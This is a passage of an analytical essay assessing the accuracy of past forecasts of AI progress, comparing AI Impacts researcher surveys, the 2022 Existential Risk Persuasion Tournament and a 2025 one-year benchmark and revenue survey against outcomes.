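Alexander suggests that the second survey did so much worse than the first because of a version of Platt's Law, in which the number of years people give depends on how hard a task seems and not on the current year. Someone who always says "six years" about a task of medium difficulty will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first answer will look much more accurate than the second, although the respondent knew no more in 2016 than in 2022.

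### Were the 2016 answers really unbiased?

A simple count of the dates in the article gives a slightly different result for the 2016 survey, with six milestones early, two on time and eight late. Three of the eight were late by a year or less, and the definition of "feasible" could explain those delays. The other five were overdue in June 2023.

Two of the six early milestones are doubtful. When grading the 2016 survey, Alexander counted AI as able to build a 3D model of a scene from a short video, and to transcribe varied accents as well as a person. When grading the 2022 survey, he listed both as not yet reached. Without them, the 2016 count is four early and eight late, which would suggest that the researchers expected too much. The date of the history essay milestone is also uncertain, because he gives it as 2023 in one place and 2022 in another.

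A larger problem is that the question was asked in two formats, and the grading uses only the half of respondents who named a year. The other half gave probabilities, which tended to imply later dates, as with HLMI. For one image-classification task, respondents who named a year gave a 50% chance by 2020, while those who gave probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2026.

If the gap were six years for every milestone, adding six years to the 2016 dates would mean that all 11 milestones AI had reached came earlier than predicted, and that none of the others were due by 2023. The 2022 survey had the same lopsided result. The gap surely varied from task to task, but the finding that the 2016 researchers were unbiased depends heavily on which half of them we look at.

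The 2016 researchers' forecasts look fairly well calibrated on how many milestones AI would reach by 2023, but they were only slightly better than chance at identifying which ones. The researchers gave 11 of the 32 milestones a median date of 2023 or earlier, and by the more generous grading AI had reached 11 by mid-2023. Only five of the milestones they predicted were among those reached. Picking 11 at random would have got 3.8 right on average.

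The 2022 researchers ordered the milestones almost as well as the 2016 researchers did. To compare them, we can take every pair made up of one milestone that AI had reached by mid-2023 and one that it hadn't, and check whether the reached one had the earlier median predicted date. If we use the stricter list of nine reached milestones for both surveys and count ties as half, it did in 68% of pairs in the 2016 survey and 67% in the 2022 survey. Random guessing would score 50%. Both groups knew something about which tasks were easier, and the surveys' very different reputations come almost entirely from how far away the predicted dates were.

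The predicted order was so poor partly because many of the medians were round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years ahead, and in 2022, 16 of them were exactly five years ahead, so about half of the tasks had the same predicted date each time, which gave little information about which would come first.

These round numbers are also evidence against the idea that researchers always predict a milestone is the same number of years away. The most common answer moved only from 2026 to 2027 between the surveys, so these respondents mostly kept to roughly the same date. Alexander found that the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later over the six years, but part of that shift was unavoidable, because researchers who had predicted something for 2021 had to name a later year if it still hadn't happened in 2022.

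### How bad was the 2022 survey?

No milestone could have been graded late in June 2023, because the earliest median forecast in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds. Every milestone had either been met early or was still pending, so the tally of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems.

Suppose that each of the 29 milestones AI had not reached by the time of the survey had a constant chance of arriving each year, set to match its median predicted date. We would expect three or four to arrive within a year. By Alexander's grading, six did, which is more than expected but not shockingly so.

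The 10% dates are a better test, because a milestone can come before its 10% date at any time. If the researchers were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should eventually arrive before their 10% dates, but eight already had. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated panel would see eight or more early arrivals only about 1% of the time. But they were far from independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the milestones. If it had come out two years later, the same forecasts would have looked much better in June 2023.

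The results here also depend on how the milestones are graded. Grace and colleagues' full wording of the milestones is often stricter than the short labels. Two of the milestones credited to ChatGPT require AI to answer questions better than an expert who has internet access, "having found the answers on the internet", but ChatGPT could not search the web when it came out. Another requires AI to explain a machine's moves, concisely and completely, in any computer game that machines play well, and it is doubtful that ChatGPT could do this in 2022.

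If a strict grader rejected these three and excluded the three that AI had reached before the survey, two or three out of 29 would remain. We would expect about that many from a well-calibrated panel. But the number could only rise after June 2023, because many of the remaining 10% dates were probably still to come.

The poker answer is harder to excuse, because respondents didn't need to forecast anything, only to be aware of a well-known result from three years earlier. One likely reason for the error is that respondents got their four tasks at random, so a computer vision researcher might have been asked about poker. Experts in one part of AI evidently don't always know what the rest of the field can already do, which makes it hard for them to forecast its progress over the next year.

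### Mathematics

By June 2023, the most distant predictions from 2016 were still untested. The researchers could be judged only on milestones that AI had reached or that were already due, so no measured error could be larger than about seven years. Most of the larger errors could only show up later, as they did in mathematics.

The table gives the median dates for nine milestones. The outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander, and those for mathematics rely on Todd's account of 2026. The 2023 forecast dates come from pooled curves, not from the median answers of people who named a year, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Grace and colleagues report that this pooled forecast gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, which the table shows as "by 2033".

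| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | When AI reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | by 2033 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | by 2033 | 2023 |
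| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | by 2033 | not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing-store employee | 2021 | 2027 | by 2033 | not by June 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | by 2033 | 2026 or earlier |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | probably 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem | not asked | not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

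The last milestone requires AI to take a list of famous open problems and solve one "without more input from humans". The survey's main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Todd, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to do this in about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. A survey 21 months earlier had put the milestone about 30 years away. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, a strict grader might say that the agents had human input. The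 forecast would still be wrong by about as much, because, as Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

If we assume a constant yearly chance that reaches 50% after 30 years, the researchers gave such an early solution, within the first 21 months, a probability of about 4%. Laplace's rule gives about 2.5% if we count from 1956 and 6.5% if we count from 2000, when the institute announced the prizes. On this estimate, the researchers' forecast scored within about 0.7 bits of both versions, better than the one from 1956 and worse than the one from 2000. The real pooled curve may have given an early solution more than 4%, because respondents disagree so much that some must have expected one soon. Still, a median of 2054 gave readers almost no warning of a solution within two years.

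The forecast was also hard to reconcile with the same survey's date for HLMI, which was 2042, about 12 years earlier. Both dates could be right, because no person had solved these problems either, so machines could outperform every working mathematician and still need time to solve them. But 12 years seems long for machines that would be better than people at mathematical research and much cheaper to run. In 2023 the two dates were only three years apart.

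The prediction about publishable theorems missed by even more. The 2016 median was 2066, about 40 years too late if AI reached the milestone in 2026. Solving hundreds of open problems in a matter of weeks looks routine, but the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and solving problems that people have posed doesn't show that it can. A strict grader might therefore say that AI hasn't reached the milestone yet, but 2066 would look accurate only if that remained true for decades.

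ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not noticeably change researchers' forecasts about theorems. When Grace and colleagues compared people who had answered in the same format, the forecast date moved by less than a month between 2022 and 2023, with a margin of error of about seven years in either direction. Over the same 14 months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The table's dates for theorems, 2037 in 2022 and 2045 in 2023, differ because they were calculated in different ways.

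The Putnam forecasts are more encouraging about shorter ranges. Putnam problems have known solutions, and some students solve them in an exam, so a lab that can settle famous open problems can almost certainly match the best entrants. The 2016 median of 2051 was therefore at least 25 years too late. By 2022, still before ChatGPT, researchers had seen that mathematics was becoming easier for AI and had moved the median to 2027, which was probably only a year or a few years too late. However, they also predicted 2027 for half of all the milestones, so they may have been partly lucky.

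Sarma and colleagues describe a different expert panel from 2025 that also disagreed about mathematics. A quarter of its members gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave a 30% chance.

### Laundry, Lego and Angry Birds

Predictions about physical tasks could instead be too early. In 2016 the median researcher expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee by 2021. By Alexander's grading, robots still could not do this in 2023. (His summary of the milestone mentions "the best humans", but the actual question set this lower standard.) In 2022 researchers predicted 2027, again about five years away.

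The laundry forecast is better evidence of over-optimism than the Angry Birds forecast. The leading labs had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, and respondents were told to ignore whether a lab would choose to. AI may have failed to beat the best players only because nobody with enough money tried. A machine that folded laundry as well as a shop employee would be worth a lot of money, so there was probably none in 2023 because nobody could build one.

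The researchers also got the order of physical and mathematical tasks wrong. In 2016 they expected robots to assemble any Lego set and outrun the fastest people over five kilometres 25 years before AI matched the best entrants in the Putnam maths competition. In 2023 they still expected laundry and Lego to come before the Putnam. They also expected a robot to be able to wire a new house within 17 years and AI to solve a famous unsolved maths problem within 27, but AI solved one in three years.

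HLMI arrives only when machines can do every task, so physical tasks matter a great deal to its timing. Suppose researchers predict that machines will prove theorems in 2060 and do laundry in 2030, which puts HLMI in 2060 at the earliest. If machines then prove theorems in 2026 and do laundry in 2045, the first prediction was 34 years too late and the second was 15 years too early. Anyone who responded to the theorems by also moving HLMI 34 years earlier, from 2060 to 2026, would expect it at least 19 years too soon, because machines couldn't do laundry until 2045.

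## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and superforecasters three years on

Surveys of AI researchers can't show whether somebody else would have predicted the same milestones better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, put experts and superforecasters into one contest and gave them the same questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, so it ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Its main subject was the chance that AI, engineered diseases or nuclear war would kill much or all of humanity by 2100, but it also had dozens of questions about the next few years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and FRI summarised the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

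### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, whose forecasting record came mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, diseases, climate or existential risk in general, typically from universities, research labs and think tanks.

The tournament almost certainly had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post by FRI staff, gives the reverse. The tournament's published paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the paper, reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all the stages. A reader commenting under FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Together, these figures imply that about 89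 superforecasters (72 ÷ 0.81) and 80 experts (39 ÷ 0.49) started.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts left before the tournament ended, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

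The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated the questions again and revised their forecasts. This took far more effort than AI Impacts' survey, which respondents completed in a quarter of an hour. One tournament participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics.

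FRI offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. Such prizes don't work for questions about 2100, because few participants will be around to collect them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified slow feedback as a basic problem for these tournaments. FRI therefore also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. It calls the second skill intersubjective accuracy, and wanted to test whether this skill could be an early sign of who forecasts well over long ranges.

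### Four surprises about AI

Four of the resolved questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, and how many bits better the experts scored. Experts here are people forecasting in their own field.

| Test | What AI has to do | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' edge, bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
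| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY | Answer questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Win a gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |

AI did better on all four than either group thought likely. The Olympiad was the biggest surprise. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified gold-medal score of 35 out of 42, working in ordinary language within the human time limit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that the company's systems had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier with 28 points, but they needed days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into formal notation first.

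The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so they scored log₂(8.6/2.3) ≈ 1.9 bits better. But a forecast of 50% would have beaten the experts by 2.5 bits and the superforecasters by 4.4.

Laplace's rule is a more natural baseline than a coin flip, which is harsh because it treats gold within three years as an even chance, and hardly anyone had reason to think so in 2022. Counting from 1956, the rule gives a chance of 3/70, or 4.3%, for the next three years. The experts beat that by one bit, and the superforecasters fell short of it by 0.9 bits. But if people had seriously tried for only three years, the rule would have given 43%, well above both groups' forecasts.

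The superforecasters also had little to gain from going so low. If no AI had won gold in time, they would have scored only 0.1 bits better than the experts. Under the log score, forecasting 2.3% instead of 8.6% gives a better expected score only when the true chance is below about 5%. Going that low takes a lot of confidence when a technology is improving quickly, though it might be sensible for a coup in a stable country.

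The last column adds up to a six-bit advantage for the experts. If the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the whole set of results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that the experts knew more.

The questions were far from independent, though, because all four depended mainly on how fast language models and similar systems improved. In the extreme case, either all four results happen or none do, so there is only one question. On average the experts gave the observed results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, so the experts' edge on that single question would be 1.3 bits. The evidence probably favors the experts by between 1.3 and six bits, and I would put the figure nearer the lower end.

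In all four surprises, AI also progressed faster than forecast, so a group that expected faster progress would have been more accurate on every question, regardless of how much it knew. Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake in a 2021 contest described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1% within a year, and it reached 67.5%.

The climate questions suggest that some of the AI experts' edge over the superforecasters may come from expecting fast progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both times the experts expected more progress than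 the superforecasters and were further off. These were different experts from the ones who forecast AI, and two questions are weak evidence. But if specialists tend to expect their own field to move fast, how insightful they look will depend on whether it does.

### All 38 questions together

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

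Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

When events are unlikely, a forecaster can barely beat a prediction of "no change" without knowing which events will happen. If none of 20 events happens, someone who gave each a 0% chance gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a careful forecaster who gave each 5% gets 0.0025. Even if one of the 20 happens, so that 5% was exactly the right probability, the careful forecaster scores 0.0475 and the "no change" forecaster 0.05.

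On the AI tests, predicting no change would have failed badly, but extending the trend might have worked well. The best MMLU score rose by 23.5 percentage points in the year to June 2022. Another year at that pace would have taken it to 91%, about five points above the actual best score of 86.4% in June 2023. The trend could not have continued much longer without passing 100%. Still, extending it for a year would have led a forecaster to expect the high scores that the experts thought only 25% likely. FRI's summary compares people with the simple rules only across all 38 questions, so it doesn't show whether the AI experts' judgement added anything to the trend.

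*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* shows that tournament participants expected spending on AI training to grow more slowly than Epoch AI estimated. The superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6% to 11% a year and the experts' 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Spending would double in about four years at the experts' highest rate and in less than two and a half at Epoch AI's lowest. The comparison pools AI specialists with the other experts because few specialists answered these questions, and it may understate what the specialists knew.

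Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the two groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is like moving from the 50th to the 84th percentile. That improvement is more than five times the largest gap between groups. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the existing trend.

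### Short-range accuracy and views about 2100

Participants disagreed most about the distant future. The median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, and few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion.

FRI hoped that the short-range scores would help show which side to believe. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the others, so their record gives no reason to favor either the 6% or the 1% estimate.

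People who forecast well over three years may still forecast better than others over 80. Nobody can measure long-range accuracy yet, so FRI compared short-range accuracy with long-range opinions. If the right probability for some risk were 5%, all the accurate short-range forecasters might say 5% while the inaccurate ones split evenly between 1% and 9%. Both groups would average 5%, so accuracy would have no correlation with how worried people are, even though only the accurate short-range forecasters would be right about the risk.

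A weak correlation was also likely because the two sides mostly agreed about the near future. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about nearer AI outcomes than about AI risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly concerned about AI risk made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. If two people give the same forecasts for 2024 and very different ones for 2100, we can't use their 2024 scores to judge which of them is right about 2100.

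Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views once there was little risk of an embarrassing score. Participants have offered practical explanations for why so few changed their minds. Some found written comment threads a poor way to discuss complicated subjects, and one remembered waiting more than a week for replies, by which time that person had forgotten the details.

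The test could also have missed a modest real correlation. With 111 people, roughly the number who finished, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.19 in either direction. Nearly every participant was a skilled forecaster or a specialist, which makes any effect of skill harder to see. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with ones about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone very good at forecasting AI might have had an average score.

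Long-range forecasts may also depend on the format in which people answer. When FRI surveyed the public about extinction, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, since most had considered the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. Nobody had tested this, however, and any such effect would make a link between accuracy and opinion even harder to detect.

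The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. One reason is that the people most concerned about AI overestimated how concerned the others were. This error may be a sign of poor judgement in general, but it is weak evidence about AI itself, since someone can accurately predict what other people believe and still share their mistakes.

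These correlations concern the size of various risks and are little evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. Participants forecast that too, and the superforecasters' median date was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts, only nine of whom specialised in AI. On this question, the resolved forecasts slightly favour the experts, because progress was faster than both groups expected and the superforecasters underestimated it more. But inferring an earlier date for advanced AI from better test scores requires a view on how closely the tests relate to everything else such a system must do, and the tournament didn't score anyone on that.

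The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The experts will score 3.2 bits better on that question if he has, and the superforecasters 0.1 bits better if he hasn't. Other questions cover the share of people in the labour force and American spending on computing research, which don't depend on one person's opinion.

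## One-year forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue in 2025

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress over three years. At the end of 2024, a group that expected unusually fast progress forecast just one year ahead. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, and AI Futures Project ran a survey about where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. They asked about five benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), company revenue, risk levels and public concern.

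Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, on a mailing list and through their own networks, so the respondents selected themselves. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, found that most were fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

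Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030. In AI Impacts' survey of published researchers, which ran at about the same time, the corresponding year was 2042. Part of that gap comes from the definition, because AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, which excludes physical tasks such as folding laundry. But people who expect advanced AI soon are also more likely to follow AI Digest. No superforecasters or members of the public answered the same questions, so the forecasts can only be compared with simple baselines.

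### How much of the change they foresaw

The six main quantities have different units, but one measure works for all of them:

share foreseen = (forecast − start) / (outcome − start)

A perfect forecast gets 100%, and a forecast of no change gets 0%. Anything between 0% and 200% is closer to the outcome than "no change" would have been. These were the median forecasts:

| Measure | What it covers | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Share foreseen |
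| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering; an expert's reference solution scores 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
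| Revenue | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, latest month × 12 | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all six measures. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other three.

Some respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, several thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard, without considering how fast scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to keep climbing until they levelled off near 90%, but progress slowed before that.

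AI 2027 contained a worse forecast for SWE-bench Verified. According to AI Futures Project, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. The forecast was off by 10.5 points after a few months, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 2.5 points.

### The model that appeared halfway through

The share foreseen depends heavily on the starting value, and some starting values in the table were out of date before the survey closed. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model than its predecessors, in December 2024. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after.

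The median forecast for FrontierMath combines forecasts made before and after o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%, and both groups were well off. By Epoch AI's account, the median before o3 was around 30 points too low and the median after it around 10 points too high, which puts them at roughly 11% and 51%. The combined median still covered 96% of the change from 24%, so it seems to have been excellent whether we start from 2% or 24%.

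The first group predicted less than a quarter of the actual rise from 2%, and by the end of 2024 o3 had already passed the group's forecast for the end of 2025. The second group predicted a rise from 24% that was about 1.6 times the actual one. The overall median was accurate largely because these errors offset each other. Some people who knew the benchmark well also overreacted to o3. An analyst at Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, wrote in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

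Other starting values raise smaller doubts. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Starting from 45%, the median forecast of 62% implies only 46% of the actual change, though respondents would probably have forecast more than 62% if they had known the right figure. For SWE-bench Verified, the change implied by the median forecast rises from 127% to 177% of the actual change if we start from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3. Binksmith and colleagues rejected that score because o3 had five attempts at each problem.

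### The 2021 contest on mathematics

The people who forecast FrontierMath before o3 underestimated progress, much as entrants in an earlier contest had. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from 60 to 70 people on the platform Hypermind. One question was how well AI would do by 30 June 2022 on MATH, the set of competition problems that also appeared in the tournament. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The contestants forecast 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%, so the gain they predicted was only 13% of the actual gain. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, it was 56%.

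The MATH result was partly bad luck. Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high. When scores move in jumps, a one-year forecast can look badly wrong or slightly optimistic depending on which side of the deadline a jump falls.

Bad luck doesn't fully excuse the forecasters. Someone who thinks a jump is possible but can't say when should give a wide range, and the actual score of 50.3% fell outside the contestants' 90% interval. Samotsvety, the team whose forecast for human-level AI came out earlier than Cotra's, separately gave only about a one in four chance that AI would score that high on MATH even by 2026.

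The contest tested general forecasters more than AI specialists. Sarma and colleagues note that in the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath in late 2024 were both new benchmarks on which AI scored close to zero. Forecasters had almost no trend to extend, and those low scores were a poor guide to scores the following year.

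### Did they beat the trend?

For the older benchmarks there was a trend, and a forecaster could simply have extended it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published in February 2025, did this with a statistical model for three of the five. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives these forecasts for January 2026, assuming that developers work hard to get the best out of their models:

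| Benchmark | Trend model | Survey median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The model did slightly better than the survey on two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench, where it predicted only a quarter of the change. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of its seven tasks, so that comparison is a little uncertain. The respondents' judgement seems to have improved a lot on the trend for RE-Bench, but it added nothing on the other two benchmarks.

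Extrapolations of OSWorld scores depend heavily on the choice of trend. The best score doubled from about 12% to 24.5% in the eight months to the end of 2024. A straight line through those points reaches 43% a year later, while doubling every eight months reaches 69%. The survey median was 60%, and the outcome was 72.6%. That outcome is hard to compare with the earlier scores because the benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

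Extending past revenue trends would have produced a better forecast than the median respondent's. The survey page listed past figures for each company. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. At those growth rates, OpenAI would have reached about $18 billion by the end of 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion. Even without xAI, a forecast of their combined revenue, roughly $24.5 billion, would have predicted 77% of the change, compared with 44% for the median respondent.

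Choosing that trend would have been bold, because OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024. A forecaster who extended the growth of those two months would have predicted less than $6 billion for the company.

### Why revenue and risk levels were harder

Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, but revenue figures for private companies come from occasional press reports. Respondents started from $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure that was already months old. Epoch AI thinks the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected start, but it grew 4.8-fold from there.

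The share foreseen also makes the revenue forecast look worse than it was. It is calculated in dollars, and a company that keeps tripling its revenue adds far more dollars each year than the year before. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4 from the figure on the page, and it multiplied by 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, the share foreseen is about 65% (log(3.4)/log(6.5)), above the 57% for Cybench. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecast of 60% can't be more than 40 points too low.

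Respondents had hardly any past data for the questions about risk. OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having risen, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

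Most respondents got the weapons question wrong. Many argued that AI would not come up with truly new threats, which seems to have been right. But OpenAI's "high" rating also applied to a model that gave people with basic training meaningful help in making a known type of weapon, which few respondents expected.

It is unclear, however, whether the weapons question should count. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to resolve the question. Leaving it out improves the average Brier score to 0.14. OpenAI also dropped its persuasion rating, so nobody could score a fourth question. Benchmarks can change too, but they seldom disappear during the forecast period.

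Respondents, however, overestimated public concern. In Gallup's 2024 polls, about 0.45% of Americans named advances in computers and technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. This is the only numerical question on which a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate than the median forecast.

### Early and late dates for HLMI

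People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the early group's average accuracy score was −0.014 and the late group's was +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). In the tournament, too, there was almost no link between accuracy over three years and opinions about 2100.

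The respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. Those who expected HLMI later did just as well on benchmarks, so this accuracy supports their dates as much as it supports 2030. AI Futures Project points out that one might naively conclude from the respondents' accuracy that HLMI is on course for 2030.

Someone can also predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that HLMI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards HLMI, a question no 2025 benchmark score could settle. RE-Bench tasks, for example, give quick feedback and can be done one at a time, whereas real AI research involves huge amounts of code and many jobs running in parallel.

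Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI questions 6 to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters who do well can get more weight on distant questions. In this survey, such weighting would hardly have favoured either camp. It might work better for individuals, but a ranking from a single year partly reflects when people answered. For example, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 who had answered before o3.

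### Ranges that were too narrow

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over all seven numerical questions was 77%, close to the 80% expected if the intervals were well calibrated. That is a good result, but it rests on only seven questions, and everyone who answered a question was tested on the same outcome. If the forecasts for a question happen to be centred on the right number, even narrow intervals will mostly contain it.

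Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, found that readers of his website gave forecast ranges that were much too narrow. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) had posed about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. For half of them, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One was about the share of human competitors that the best AI would beat in a programming contest.

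Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could tell that the ranges were too narrow without waiting for 2027. Each reader was 90% sure of their range, but on the programming question no possible outcome lay inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the readers had to be wrong. This would happen, for example, if half of them answered "30% to 60%" and the other half "70% to 95%". Readers who knew nothing about programming contests could have answered "0% to 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found similar overconfidence on the other questions.

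AI Digest's respondents may have done better because they were forecasting only a year ahead and could see the current figures. Intervals were also optional, so respondents who found them difficult could leave them out.

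## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and the surprises of 2026

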